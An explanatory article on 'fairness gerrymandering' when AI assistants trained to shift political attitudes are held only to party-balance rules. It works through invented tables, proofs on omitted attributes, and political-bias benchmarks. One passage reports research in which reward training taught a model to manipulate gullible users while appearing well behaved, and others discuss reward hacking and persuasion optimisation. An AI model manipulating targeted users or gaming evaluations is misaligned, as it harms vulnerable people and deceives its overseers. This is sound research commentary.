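# Fairness gerrymandering when political balance rules cover only party labels

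## Party balance and the idea of fairness gerrymandering

Fairness gerrymandering occurs when a system treats the groups named in a fairness rule equally but treats other groups, or subgroups of the named ones, very unequally. The term comes from machine learning research on classifiers, programs that sort people into categories such as "accept" and "reject". The same failure could arise if developers trained an AI assistant to change how its users think or feel about politics and required only that Democrats and Republicans change by equal amounts. The assistant could then affect religious people, the young, or one side of the dispute over gun control much more than everyone else and still meet that requirement.

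Take an assistant that a company has trained to make people feel warmer toward the opposing party. Survey researchers measure such warmth on a "feeling thermometer" that runs from 0 (very cold) to 100 (very warm). Suppose that half of the users in each party are religious and half secular, and that talking to the assistant changes their warmth by these amounts:

| | Religious users | Secular users | Party average |
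|---|---|---|---|
| Democrats | −4 | +8 | +2 |
| Republicans | −4 | +8 | +2 |

Both parties warm by 2 degrees, so the assistant passes any rule that compares party averages. Yet religious users in both parties end up colder toward their opponents than they began, and the effect on them differs from the effect on secular users by 12 degrees. This can happen without anyone intending it. If a way of talking appeals to secular users but irritates religious ones, and the gain outweighs the loss, the average rises, so training that rewards the average will favour it. Real parties do not split evenly by religion, which changes the numbers, but the same pattern can still occur.

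The example is invented. The failure it illustrates has been predicted, but no published study documents it in a deployed system. The prediction is based on research into classifiers, where fairness gerrymandering occurs in real data, and on experiments that measure how conversations with AI affect people's attitudes.

### Measuring movement

In most of these experiments, people answered the same questions before and after a conversation. In *Challenging Partisan Expectations Reduces Political Polarization* (Kim, Seckin and colleagues, 2026), 1,983 American Democrats and Republicans talked with a chatbot that posed as a Democrat or a Republican and either agreed or disagreed with them on an issue they had picked. Before and after the conversation, participants rated their warmth toward each party, how much they agreed with their own stated position, and how much they thought each party would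 agree with it.

When the chatbot posed as a member of the opposing party who agreed with the participant, the gap between participants' warmth toward their own party and toward the other was about 5 points smaller than when it posed as an agreeing member of their own party. Participants' positions on the issue barely changed. A chatbot posing as a disagreeing member of their own party also narrowed the gap, by about 3 points, but mostly because participants felt less warmly toward their own party. A developer who wants to reward "less polarization" therefore has to decide which of these measures to reward and when to take it, because almost all the differences had vanished in a follow-up survey at least four weeks later.

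A before-and-after difference is also not yet an effect of the conversation. News may break between the two surveys. Some people guess what the researchers hope to hear, and unusually extreme answers tend to drift back toward the middle the second time. A control group deals with this. Researchers assign some participants at random to skip the conversation, or to have an irrelevant one, and ask them the same questions. Whatever else changes people's answers should change the control group's answers too, so the researchers subtract it. The remainder is movement, the change in attitude that talking to the AI caused. For any group g,

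movement of g = (average change among members of g who talked to the assistant) − (average change among members of g in the control group).

If Democrats who used the assistant warmed by 3 degrees and Democrats in the control group warmed by 1, the Democrats' movement is 2 degrees. Because random assignment makes the two groups alike at the start, researchers can also compare the final answers alone. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) defined their persuasive effect this way in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, across experiments with 76,977 British adults. Both methods give averages for groups. A single person's movement can only be estimated, because nobody can both have and not have the same conversation.

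*DeliberationBench* (Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx, 2026) illustrates how results can mislead without a control group. In the study, 4,088 Americans each talked with one of six AI models. A randomly chosen quarter talked about travel, and the rest discussed policy proposals. Half of the policy topics concerned chatbots, and simply using one might have shifted opinions about them. Participants' opinions were further apart after the policy conversations than before, and this increase was statistically significant, but the difference from the travel group was not. Anyone who looked only at the people in the policy conversations would have concluded that the models polarized them, which the evidence does not clearly support.

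*Synthetic Contact with AI Reduces Cross-Partisan Animosity* (2026) compared three groups of Democrats. One spent ten minutes with a chatbot playing a Republican, another debated with a chatbot whether cats or dogs are better, and the third played Space Invaders. The cats-and-dogs group controls for the effect of chatting with a machine at all, and the Space Invaders group controls for the effect of ten minutes passing. The design cannot test any kind of party balance because the sample included no Republicans.

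### Civic rewards and why designers would balance them

Developers shape an AI model's behaviour partly through rewards, which are numerical scores they train the model to increase. A civic reward gives the model a higher score for a measured change in users' civic or political attitudes, such as warmth toward opponents or trust in elections.

The closest published work to a civic reward is a study of persuasion. Hackenburg and colleagues took 56,283 conversations in which an AI model had argued for a set position, and trained a second model to predict from the dialogue how far the person's belief would shift. At each turn of a new conversation, the first model produced at least 12 candidate replies, and the system sent the one with the highest predicted shift. This raised the persuasive effect of open-source models by 2.32 percentage points and of commercial models by about 0.6. The researchers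 wanted to find out how persuasive AI can become and had no civic aim. They used the predictor to select replies, whereas a civic reward would retrain the model that writes them, but that training would also need a predictor of attitude change. The methods that made models more persuasive also made them less accurate, an early sign that qualities left out of the score can suffer.

Social media research has taken a different approach to the idea. In *Embedding Democratic Values into Social Media AIs via Societal Objective Functions* (2023), researchers turned a survey measure of anti-democratic attitudes into instructions for GPT-4, which scored posts so that a feed could rank the worst ones lower. The system scored what people read but did not measure whether their attitudes changed. Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues measured this in *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization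 via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (2024). They reordered volunteers' feeds on X for a week, and those who saw fewer hostile political posts became about 2 degrees warmer toward the other party than a control group.

Anyone who rewards a model for changing political attitudes will be accused of helping one side. Hewitt and colleagues describe how the left and the right each fear that the other will gain influence through the leanings of particular models. They also point to legal pressure, including an American executive order against "woke AI". A party-balance rule answers the accusation directly by requiring that average movement be equal for Democrats and Republicans. It is also easy to apply, since American political surveys routinely ask about party. However, Hewitt and colleagues warn developers against using their own benchmark as a training target. The benchmark compares AI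 influence with the opinion changes that follow organised discussion among citizens, and a model could match those changes in a quite different way. The warning also applies to party balance, which describes the outcome for two groups but not how the model produced it.

### Where the term comes from

In politics, gerrymandering means drawing electoral districts to a party's advantage, for instance by packing the opponents' voters into one district. Kearns, Neel and colleagues (2018), in *Preventing Fairness Gerrymandering*, carried the word over to machine learning with a small example. Imagine a population divided evenly and independently by race (black or white) and gender, and a classifier that accepts only black men and white women. The acceptance rates are:

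| | Men | Women | Both genders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 100% | 0% | 50% |
| White | 0% | 100% | 50% |
| Both races | 50% | 50% | 50% |

A check by race shows 50% for each race, and a check by gender shows 50% for each gender. The classifier passes both checks, although it treats the combinations of race and gender as unequally as possible.

The abstract calls such gerrymandering "intentional or inadvertent", and the inadvertent kind is more troubling for anyone who trains models. Lerner (2018), in *Combatting 'Fairness Gerrymandering' with Socially Conscious Algorithms*, reports an example from Aaron Roth, one of the four researchers. An algorithm required to equalise its errors by race, by gender and by income can do so and still make many errors about poor black women, because nothing in those requirements prevents it. Kearns and colleagues found such violations when they applied standard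 learning methods to real datasets, so the problem in the race and gender table also occurs in practice.

Courts met the problem before computer scientists did. Hsu, Huang and Juba (2024), in *Distribution-Specific Auditing for Subgroup Fairness*, recall *DeGraffenreid v. General Motors*, in which five black women sued the carmaker over a seniority system that worked against them. The court would not let them sue specifically as black women. The judge worried about a proliferation of protected classes, and the number of combinations does grow exponentially with the number of traits. Popoola and Sheppard (2026), in *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, extend the term "fairness gerrymandering" to the explanations that accompany a model's decisions, which can also look fair by single traits but unfair by combinations.

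### Omitted intersections and omitted attributes

The classifier that accepts black men and white women passes the check because the check tests race and gender separately. Both traits are on record, but their combination is an omitted intersection, which the check never tests. The assistant that divides religious from secular users passes because religiosity is an omitted attribute, a trait that the rule does not cover at all. A single comparison by religion would expose the division.

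Fairness researchers knew about the problem of omitted attributes before it was called fairness gerrymandering. *Fairness Through Awareness* (2011) points out that equal treatment of a group does not guarantee equal treatment of its subgroups. In its example, an advertiser shows an ad equally often to a protected group and to everyone else, but picks members of the protected group who are likely to want the product and outsiders who are not. The equality rule does not cover interest in the product, which is the trait the advertiser selects on. Lerner gives the reverse case, in which a racist country club owner satisfies the rules on fair advertising by showing ads to minorities who live far away and cannot afford the dues.

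The distinction matters because the standard remedy addresses only one of the two failures. Kearns and colleagues propose searching a very large family of subgroups, built from combinations of protected attributes, for the one that fares worst. In their model each person also has unprotected attributes, and an auditor may not have access to these or even know they exist. The search can therefore detect unfairness to young Republicans if the data include age and party, but not unfairness to religious people if nobody asked about religion.

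The opening example shows how complete the blindness can be. Suppose that the assistant's effect depends on religion alone, and let r be the religious share of some group. The group's movement is then

−4r + 8(1 − r) = 8 − 12r.

Suppose the data hold party, age, gender and education. If r is one half in every group that these traits can define, every group moves by exactly 2 degrees, and a search through a million combinations finds no gap. If instead 70% of older users and 30% of younger users are religious, the older group moves by −0.4 degrees and the younger by +4.4. An audit by age will find this gap of 4.8 degrees, but the gap is less than half the true one of 12 degrees and looks like an effect of age.

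Age in this case is a proxy, a recorded trait that correlates with the missing one. In *Multiaccuracy and Multicalibration via Proxy Groups*, which covers models that predict yes-or-no outcomes, Bharti, Clemens-Sewall and colleagues (2025) note that no method can guarantee a model is fair to groups without their true labels. A proxy can still put an upper limit on the unfairness. That limit is the unfairness measured on the proxy group plus a margin of at most the proxy's error rate, so it gets tighter as the proxy gets more accurate and may be useless if the proxy is poor. The result does not transfer directly to attitudes, since movement in attitudes is not a prediction error and no one observes it person by person. Applying the result also requires knowing how often the proxy errs, which for religiosity means that somebody must have asked at least some people about their religion.

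Recording the trait is necessary, but combinations of traits still need to be searched. In a variant of the opening example, religious Democrats and secular Republicans warm by 8 degrees, while secular Democrats and religious Republicans cool by 4. Democrats, Republicans, religious users and secular users all average +2. The assistant therefore passes a check by party and a check by religion, and only checking party and religion together reveals the users it has made more hostile.

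The feed experiment by Piccardi and colleagues shows how easily a careful study can leave out an attribute. They tested whether the effect differed between Democrats and Republicans, found no significant difference, and called the effect "consistent and bipartisan". Their participant tables list party, gender, age, race, education and income, but not religion. Nothing suggests that the reordered feeds affected religious and secular people differently, but the reported results could not have revealed such a difference.

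## Writing the balance rule and finding what it leaves free

To train an assistant that moves Democrats and Republicans equally, a developer has to define "equally" numerically. It could mean, for example, that both parties shift 5 points to the right, or that each shifts 5 points toward the other. Different definitions allow different shifts, but all of them constrain only the two party averages, so they leave open most of what an assistant can do to the people inside each party.

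Let D be the movement of Democrats and R the movement of Republicans, each measured against a control group as before. Suppose policy attitudes are scored from 0 (most liberal) to 100 (most conservative), so a positive D or R means a shift to the right.

### Four versions of the rule

| Rule | Condition | A result that passes | A result that fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal signed movement | D = R | Both parties move 10 points right | Democrats move 5 points right, Republicans 5 points left |
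| Equal size of movement | D and R have the same size, whatever their signs | Democrats move 5 points left, Republicans 5 points right | Democrats move 5 points right, Republicans 2 points left |
| Equal movement toward the middle | D = −R, with D zero or positive | Democrats move 5 points right, Republicans 5 points left | Both parties move 10 points right |
| No net movement | D = 0 and R = 0 | Neither party's average moves | Both parties move 1 point right |

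Requiring equal signed movement works well for attitudes that both parties could change in the same direction, such as warmth toward opponents or trust in the vote count. On tax policy, it would let an assistant move the whole electorate 10 points to the right, because both parties would move equally. But one side's policies would gain much more support, which people who worry about partisan AI want to prevent.

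A rule that requires only equal size of movement ignores direction. It allows the parties to move the same way, toward each other, or apart, so it permits polarization. A developer could adopt this rule by accident, by measuring how strongly the assistant influences each party and checking that the two strengths match.

Equal movement toward the middle suits a developer who wants to reduce polarization, but it leaves more to define. If Democrats average 30 and Republicans 80, the middle could be 50, the midpoint of the scale, or 55, halfway between the parties. "Equal" could mean the same number of points or the same fraction of the distance. If each party covers half the distance to 50, Democrats move 10 points and Republicans 15. A party's average can also move toward the middle while its members move away from it. If half of the Democrats drop from 10 to 0 and the other half rise from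 50 to 80, the Democratic average climbs from 30 to 40, but the two halves end up 80 points apart instead of 40.

This version would also fail some conversations that many people consider fair. In a deliberative poll, a random sample of citizens reads balanced briefing materials, discusses policy in small groups and questions experts, and the organisers measure opinions before and after. In the polls that Hewitt and colleagues used as their standard, the distance between the average Democrat and the average Republican shrank by 0.31 on a scale from 0 to 10. They accept that one group may change its views more than the other, because talking with people who disagree is not a partisan method, but a rule about outcomes cannot take the method into account.

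A rule requiring no net movement suits a company that wants its assistant to stay out of politics. It fits poorly with a civic reward, which encourages movement, unless the two apply to different attitudes. For instance, a developer might reward warmth toward opponents and require policy positions to stay where they were. Even then, individual answers can change a lot while the average stays the same. In the chatbot experiment by Hewitt and colleagues, participants' answers to questions on American politics changed by an average of 0.94 points in one direction or the other, on a scale from 0 to 10. The distance between the party averages changed by only 0.03, which is statistically indistinguishable from no change. Part of the 0.94 arises because people answer inconsistently when asked the same question twice, so the conversations probably caused less than that, but a comparison of party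 averages would have missed almost all of the change.

An assistant with D = 0 and R = 0 satisfies all four conditions. This is the most useful case to study because any inequality that is possible here can go undetected under every version of the rule.

None of the four conditions contains a term for people who identify with neither party. Gallup found that a record share of American adults identified with neither in 2025. In Pew Research Center's 2026 survey of 5,511 adults, 44% described themselves as independent or something else, according to EconoTimes' *Pew Finds 44% of U.S. Adults Identify as Independent or Something Else*. Suppose an assistant's users are 28% Democrats, 28% Republicans and 44% neither. If the assistant moved the last group 10 points to the right and left both parties where they were, it would pass every version of the rule, but the average user would shift 4.4 points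 to the right.

These people are not politically neutral either. Among the independents in the Gallup data, 47% called themselves moderate, 27% conservative and 24% liberal. An October 2026 poll cited by EconoTimes found that likely independent voters favoured Democratic candidates for Congress by 52% to 39%. Pollsters often ask independents which party they lean toward, and a developer could count the leaners as partisans, but this would only shrink the uncovered group, not eliminate it.

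### A balanced assistant that divides people by religion

Suppose the attitude is support for spending public money on religious schools, and an assistant moves four groups of users by these invented amounts:

| | Share of users | Movement | Share × movement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Religious Democrats | 15% | +7 | +1.05 |
| Secular Democrats | 35% | −3 | −1.05 |
| Religious Republicans | 30% | +4 | +1.20 |
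| Secular Republicans | 20% | −6 | −1.20 |

To get the average for any larger group, add up the last column for its members and divide by their combined share. The two Democratic entries cancel, and so do the two Republican ones, so both party averages are exactly 0 and the assistant passes all four versions of the rule. Grouping the same numbers by religion gives

religious users: (1.05 + 1.20) / 0.45 = +5.0 points,

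secular users: (−1.05 − 1.20) / 0.55 = −4.1 points.

The assistant has pushed religious and secular users about 9 points apart on the question, and every group in the table has moved by at least 3 points.

Training under the rule pushes an assistant toward balanced results, so two averages of exactly zero are less contrived than they look. Without such training, they would be a strange coincidence. Many different sets of movements satisfy the rule. Four groups have four movements. Requiring no net movement imposes two equations, which leaves two movements free to vary. Requiring equal signed movement imposes one equation and leaves three free. If a developer also distinguishes two age groups, two genders and two levels of education, there are 32 groups. Two equations then leave 30 movements free, so knowing that an assistant is balanced by party narrows down its effects on those groups very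 little.

### Cancellation across age groups and across issues

A developer who notices the problem might require balance by a second trait as well, say age. The omitted intersection, young Democrats as opposed to young people or Democrats in general, then remains open. In the next example each of the four cells holds a quarter of the users:

| | Young | Old | Party average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Democrats | +4 | −4 | 0 |
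| Republicans | −4 | +4 | 0 |
| Age average | 0 | 0 | 0 |

If the attitude is warmth toward the other party, an assistant could produce this pattern by talking to all users as if they were typical members of their own party. Young Democrats and old Republicans might respond well, while old Democrats and young Republicans feel misread. The pattern matches the race and gender table of Kearns and colleagues.

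When the cells are equal in size, this is the only kind of imbalance that can pass both checks. Once all the party and age averages are zero, the movement of young Democrats determines the rest. Old Democrats must move by the opposite amount to balance the party, young Republicans must do the same to balance the age group, and old Republicans must then match young Democrats. Checking pairs of traits catches this imbalance but can miss a similar one across three traits. With party, age and gender, there are eight cells. If young Democratic women move by +4 points and the sign flips each time one trait changes, young Democratic men move by −4, old Democratic men by +4, and so on. Every pair of traits then averages zero, although every cell has moved by 4 points.

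Effects can also cancel within a single person. Surveys often combine several questions into an index, and a civic reward could use one. An index might average a user's positions on gun control and immigration. If an assistant moves every user 5 points to the right on gun control and 5 points to the left on immigration, the index does not change for anyone, so even a perfect search through every possible subgroup would find nothing. Only looking at the questions one by one reveals the effect. Unequal weights allow the same kind of cancellation. If gun control counts double, a 5-point shift there cancels a 10-point shift in the other direction on immigration. Hewitt and colleagues calculated the change on each of their 65 policy questions separately, which avoids the problem.

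Cancellation across issues matters most to issue factions, the groups of people who share a position on one issue. Stray, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval*, define AI neutrality in terms of such factions. For each of 20 disputed issues, they asked participants one question, such as whether abortion should be legal, and grouped them by their answers rather than by party. A Republican who wants stricter gun laws and fewer immigrants would be grouped with most Democrats on guns and with most Republicans on immigration. A party-balance rule doesn't track such people separately. If 30% of Republicans favour stricter gun laws and an assistant moves them 7 points to the right on guns, while it moves the other 70% 3 points to the left, the average shift among Republicans is 0.

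### How sorting limits the gap

Sorting is the degree to which party membership lines up with another trait. If every religious person were a Republican and every secular person a Democrat, a rule that equalised the party averages would also equalise the religious and secular averages. Real populations are only partly sorted, but partial sorting still limits how large a gap the rule can leave between the religious and secular averages.

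To find the largest gap the rule allows between religious and secular users, suppose that no cell can move by more than M points in either direction and that both party averages are 0. The shares are those from the religious example. Among Democrats, the religious 15% can rise by the full M, so the secular 35% must fall by 0.15M / 0.35, or 0.43M, to keep the party average at zero. Among Republicans, the secular group is smaller, so it reaches its limit first. It falls by M, and the religious 30% rise by 0.20M / 0.30, or 0.67M. The average for religious users is (0.15M + 0.20M) / 0.45 = 0.78M, the average for secular users is −(0.15M + 0.20M) / 0.55 = −0.64M, and the gap between them is 1.41M.

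In each party the smaller of the two religious groups sets the limit, which gives a general formula:

largest gap = M × (share of users in the smaller religious group among Democrats + the same share among Republicans) / (religious share × secular share).

| | Religious Democrats | Secular Democrats | Religious Republicans | Secular Republicans | Largest gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No sorting | 25% | 25% | 25% | 25% | 2M |
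| Shares in the example | 15% | 35% | 30% | 20% | 1.41M |
| 90% of each party on its typical side | 5% | 45% | 45% | 5% | 0.4M |
| Complete sorting | 0% | 50% | 50% | 0% | 0 |

In the religious example, the largest movement was 7 points, so the ceiling on the gap was 9.9 points, and the actual gap was 9.1. If no group can move by more than 5 points, the ceiling is about 7 points with the example's shares and 2 points with 90% sorting.

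The protection applies to the averages of large groups and does little for people who do not fit their party. With 90% sorting, the few religious Democrats can still rise by the full M while the few secular Republicans fall by the full M, which puts the two groups 2M apart. A developer also has to work out the ceiling separately for each trait, since parties that are sharply sorted by religion may be hardly sorted by age.

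Sorting helps only if the rule requires the same signed average for both parties. If the rule instead requires equal movement toward the middle, sorting hurts. Suppose 90% of religious people are Republicans and 90% of secular people are Democrats, and the assistant moves every Republican 3 points to the left and every Democrat 3 points to the right. Religious people then move 2.4 points to the left on average, and secular people move 2.4 points to the right. The assistant has treated religious and secular members of each party identically, yet it has created a 4.8-point gap between religious and secular people as a whole that would not exist without sorting.

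The ceiling is one of several results about groups that do not appear in the data. Lenders in the United States may not collect applicants' race for car loans or credit cards, so regulators have estimated it from surnames and addresses. The federal consumer finance agency used such estimates in a case that Ally Bank settled for $98 million. Kallus, Mao and Zhou (2019), in *Assessing Algorithmic Fairness with Unobserved Protected Class Using Data Combination*, prove that this kind of evidence generally cannot determine the exact size of a racial disparity. One dataset links loan decisions to surnames and addresses, another links surnames and addresses to race, and many different disparities are compatible with both. They calculate the narrowest range that contains all of these disparities, which shrinks as surnames and addresses become more informative. Here, party takes the place of the surname,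 and the range runs from −1.41M to +1.41M. However, Kallus and colleagues study yes-or-no decisions, which can differ by at most one. Attitudes on a 100-point scale have no natural limit tight enough to be useful, so M would have to come from experiments.

Some evidence from classifiers suggests that balancing one trait can disturb another and that correlation between the traits helps. In *Fairness Improvement with Multiple Protected Attributes*, Chen, Sarro and colleagues (2023) used five datasets, on subjects such as income, reoffending and loan default, to test 11 methods for making classifiers fairer. Each dataset recorded two protected traits, and the researchers corrected for one and then checked the other. Fairness on the uncorrected trait got worse in 57.5% of the scenarios on average, and in 88.3% with the worst method.

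This can happen with one of the methods, which changes only the borderline decisions, in favour of the disadvantaged group. If it corrects for sex, the borderline cases tend to be non-white men and white women, who each have one advantaged and one disadvantaged trait. The method rejects more of the non-white men and accepts more of the white women, so women gain and non-white people lose.

Chen and colleagues also found that the damage occurred less often when the two traits were more positively correlated, as expected from the ceiling. This part of the evidence is thin because it compares ten tasks with correlations between −0.07 and +0.10, whereas 90% sorting corresponds to a correlation of 0.8.

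### How training can produce a gap without anyone intending it

A balance rule by itself doesn't push an assistant in any direction. Stray and colleagues require responses to win high approval as well as equal approval, partly because a model that refuses to answer could be free of slant and still please nobody. Here, the civic reward pushes the assistant to achieve more, while the party-balance rule requires equality between the parties. Training then favors the easiest way to satisfy both, which may be to concentrate on the people who are easiest to move.

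A small calculation makes this concrete. Each party has to move by 3 points on average, and 40% of each party is young. Moving people takes effort, which stands for whatever is in limited supply: the length of the conversation, or how far the model may stray from its original behaviour before the developer's penalties outweigh the reward. Effort rises with the square of movement, so the second point costs more than the first, and it rises three times as steeply for old users as for young ones. If y is the movement of the young and o the movement of the old, the effort per user is

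0.4 × y² + 0.6 × 3o².

Moving everyone by 3 points costs 19.8 units. At that point, a little more movement costs 6 units per point from a young user (the slope of y² is 2y) and 18 from an old one (the slope of 3o² is 6o). It therefore pays to ask more of the young and less of the old, and it keeps paying until the two slopes are equal, which happens when y = 3o. Putting this into the requirement that 0.4y + 0.6o = 3 gives:

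| | Young | Old | Party average | Effort per user |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone moves equally | 3 | 3 | 3 | 19.8 |
| Cheapest solution | 5 | 1.7 | 3 | 15 |

The lowest-effort solution saves about a quarter of the effort and moves young users three times as far as old ones, even though neither the reward nor the rule includes age. It passes a rule of equal signed movement because it does this in both parties.

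The result depends on the assumptions about effort. If effort rose equally fast for both age groups, the least-effort solution would move everyone by 3 points and no gap would appear. If effort rose in proportion to movement instead of its square, the young would shift by 7.5 points and the old would not move. Experiments would have to measure how much real groups differ in persuadability.

The rule can also create a new inequality when the parties differ in age. Suppose half of the Democrats but only 30% of the Republicans are young. A developer who required only an average of 3 points across all users would again get 5 points from every young user and 1.7 from every old one. Users of the same age would move equally whatever their party, although the Democrats' average would be 3.3 points and the Republicans' 2.7. Requiring each party to move by 3 points makes these averages equal, but users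 of the same age then move by different amounts depending on their party. Young Democrats move by 4.5 points and young Republicans by 5.6, because the Republicans have fewer easily moved members and each of them has to move further to reach the same average.

A model could produce the age gap by using one style with everybody, if that style happened to work better on the young. It could also learn to tell users apart. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) found that reward alone taught a model to do this. They trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small safety-trained language model, to win approval from simulated users. In one setting, the users discussed personal problems, such as a temptation to take drugs, as if with a therapist. The background text contained hints that some users were gullible and dependent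 on the chatbot and others were independent. The gullible users gave good ratings to replies that encouraged their harmful wishes. Even when only 2% of users were gullible, the model learned to give them such replies and to behave properly with everyone else. On standard tests for flattery and toxic language, the manipulative models often did no worse than before training.

No one had told the model to look for gullible people, so the experiment shows that a reward can lead a model to single out a small group not named in the reward. The setup differed from one with a civic reward because another language model played the users, the hints about their character were fairly plain, and the reward measured approval rather than a change in attitude. We can't infer from this experiment how often a model would single out real users by age or religion.

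### Objectives that leave attributes out

The age example is a special case of a general argument by Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*. In their model, a person cares about L attributes of the world but can only give a robot an objective that covers a smaller number, J. The robot then increases that objective for as long as it can. They illustrate this with a recommendation system whose designer cares about advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being, all of which compete for users' limited attention. If the objective contains only revenue and engagement quality, total value rises at first, then levels off and falls below its starting point. The same happens with any other pair of attributes.

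They prove in their first theorem that if this process settles down, every attribute missing from the objective ends up at its lowest possible value. If an omitted attribute were still above its minimum, the robot could lower it, use the freed resources to raise an attribute in the objective, and score higher, so the process would not have settled. This outcome might still be acceptable, but the second theorem gives the conditions under which it cannot be, because continued optimization eventually pushes the person's well-being below any given level.

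The theorems assume that the person always wants more of every attribute, and that the attributes share a common limit, so raising one leaves less room for the others. They also assume that the objective stays fixed and always increases with each attribute it covers, and that the robot pursues it to the end. The second theorem further assumes that pushing the world far enough in any direction makes it either impossible or undesirable, and that at least one omitted attribute can fall very low.

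Party balance meets these assumptions only in part. In the age example, evenness between young and old is the omitted attribute and effort is the common limit. An assistant that starts out moving everyone by 3 points can give up some evenness to move each party by as much as 3.4 points with the same 19.8 units of effort. The theorem predicts this trade, but evenness does not fall to its minimum. Once the young move three times as far as the old, further inequality would take more effort, so the process stops there. The extreme outcome, in which only the young move, appears only when effort is proportional to movement. Where a trait makes no difference to how easily people change their minds, evenness takes no extra effort, so training creates no pressure to reduce it. The argument therefore shows a risk for omitted groups that are unusually easy or unusually hard to move, not for every omitted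 group.

Wang and Huang (2026), in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, reach a similar conclusion by adapting a result from economics. Holmström and Milgrom showed in 1991 that employees with several tasks shift effort toward the ones their employer can measure. Wang and Huang treat a trained model as such an employee. A number λ between 0 and 1 describes how far the model's behaviour is driven by the evaluation rather than by the developer's real goals, which the model may have partly absorbed. A quality that the evaluation does not cover then carries only 1 − λ of its proper weight. Suppose two qualities matter equally, the evaluation covers only one of them, at its proper weight, λ is 0.8, and results grow with the square root of effort. The ideal split of effort is half and half, but the model would put 96% into the measured quality and 4% into the other.

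They use these weights to derive an index that ranks the qualities by how much the model will neglect them, and developers can compute it before releasing a model. For party balance, however, all the qualities that the evaluation leaves out get the same score, 1 − λ, so a developer cannot use the index to predict whether religious people, the young or some issue faction will fare worst. The theoretical model also requires that the developer attach some value to every quality. If nobody cares whether young and old move equally, the index does not count a difference between them as neglect, and it does not address whether people should care.

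Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell describe two remedies. The robot could hold every omitted attribute at its starting value, so that any gain on the objective is a real gain. Or the person could revise the objective at regular intervals, each time covering the attributes that matter most then. They prove that such revisions keep improving outcomes as long as the robot wastes nothing and changes the world slowly compared with the pace of revision. In the party-balance case, the first remedy would mean keeping the gaps between omitted groups at zero, and the second would mean repeated audits that add new groups to the rule. The second also assumes that the person sees the complete state of the world before each revision, including the attributes that the objective omits, but a developer who has never asked users about religion lacks that complete view.

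## What current tests of political balance measure

That developer would not learn much about religious users from current tests of political balance either. Most of these tests score what a model writes about the left and the right, without involving any users. A few measure how people's attitudes change, but they compare people mainly by party.

Balanced text can still shift readers' opinions more in one direction than the other. Suppose an assistant writes two equally long and equally well-argued essays, one for stricter gun laws and one for looser ones. Any comparison of the essays will find them balanced, but their effects also depend on what readers already believe and how much they trust a machine. Only a survey with a control group can measure those effects. Developers still mostly test text because it is cheap. A second model can grade thousands of responses, so they don't have to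 recruit participants.

### Company tests of a model's text

Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) describes a method that other researchers have since reused. A model receives two requests on the same topic from opposing sides, for instance one about Democratic and one about Republican healthcare policy. Another model then grades the two responses together, mainly on whether they are equally helpful, with similar depth and similarly strong evidence. Anthropic ran 1,350 such pairs on 150 topics. Its own two Claude models scored 94% and 95%, Gemini 2.5 Pro 97%, Grok 4 96%, GPT-5 89% and Llama 4 66%.

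The test compares requests rather than groups of people, so a religious Democrat and a secular one who type the same words count as the same user. The company also averages over all topics equally, which can hide a problem with one issue. *Clash of Languages* (Amayuelas, Siatras and colleagues, 2026) applied the same kind of grading to 11 models in 16 languages, and the grader rated 14.5% of 12,318 pairs uneven. On gender, immigration and climate change, however, only 60% to 75% of pairs were even-handed, and all 11 models tilted in the same direction. Someone who mostly asks about immigration would therefore encounter much more tilt than the average suggests.

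The measured share of even-handed pairs also depends on the grader. With three graders from different developers, the overall share ranged from 85.9% to 97.2%, although the same topics scored worst with all three. According to Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude*, one reason for such differences is that GPT-5 sometimes passed a pair in which one response sounded helpful and neutral but did not do what the user had asked.

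*Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (OpenAI, 2025) varies the politics of the person asking. It uses five wordings for each of 100 topics, from an angry liberal question through a neutral one to an angry conservative one. The grader checks for five faults: dismissing the user's view, amplifying it, offering political opinions as the model's own, covering only one side, and refusing without good reason. GPT-5 showed about 30% less bias than earlier models, and the models were least neutral on angry liberal questions. This test comes closer to comparing users, since each wording stands for a kind of person, but these imagined people differ only in how far left or right they are and how angry they sound.

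OpenAI also estimated that fewer than 0.01% of all ChatGPT responses, including recipes and computer code, show signs of political bias. If 1% of responses were political, nearly one in a hundred of those could be biased and the estimate would still hold.

### Training a model on left–right pairs

Phan, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training*, used a test of this kind as a training reward. They looked for bias that shows only when two responses are compared. For example, GPT-5.5 listed ten kinds of harm when asked to attack Christianity, but when asked to attack Islam, it declined a "blanket attack" and criticised particular laws and movements instead.

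Their test set contains 50 pairs of topics, each with one topic coded left and one coded right, such as gun control and Second Amendment rights. They asked the model to argue that each topic is good, bad, right or wrong, in five wordings each, which makes 1,000 pairs of requests. They report two scores. For Sentiment Consistency, a grader compares the two responses in a pair against a list of 38 slanting techniques, such as hedging only the facts that hurt one side. For Helpfulness Consistency, the grader rates each response separately on how fully it helps.

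The second name is slightly misleading because the score measures the average level of help without comparing the two sides. A model that fully helped the left and refused the right would score 50%, the same as a model that half-helped both.

The training method, Political Consistency Training, uses a different set of prompts. For each topic in the sentiment half of the training, the researchers first generated one left-leaning and one right-leaning response as reference points. A grader then placed each new response on a scale from 1 (left) to 5 (right), and the reward was

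reward = (score for balance, highest at 3) × (score for helpfulness).

Multiplying the two means that a useless response gets no reward however balanced it is, so the model cannot score well by hedging. For the other half of the prompts, the reward depended on helpfulness alone. Phan and colleagues trained Qwen3-14B, a small open model, on about 1,000 prompts in all. They also tested it on Anthropic's paired requests as a separate check.

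| | Sentiment Consistency | Helpfulness Consistency | Anthropic's even-handedness test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B before training | 20.9% | 51.6% | 82% |
| Qwen3-14B after training | 61.5% | 95.1% | 98% |
| GPT-5.5 | 38.0% | 76.3% | 90% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 39.3% | 64.3% | 90% |

Adding only the even-handedness instructions that Anthropic uses on its website raised Claude Opus 4.7's Sentiment Consistency to 50.8% but lowered its Helpfulness Consistency to 52.4%.

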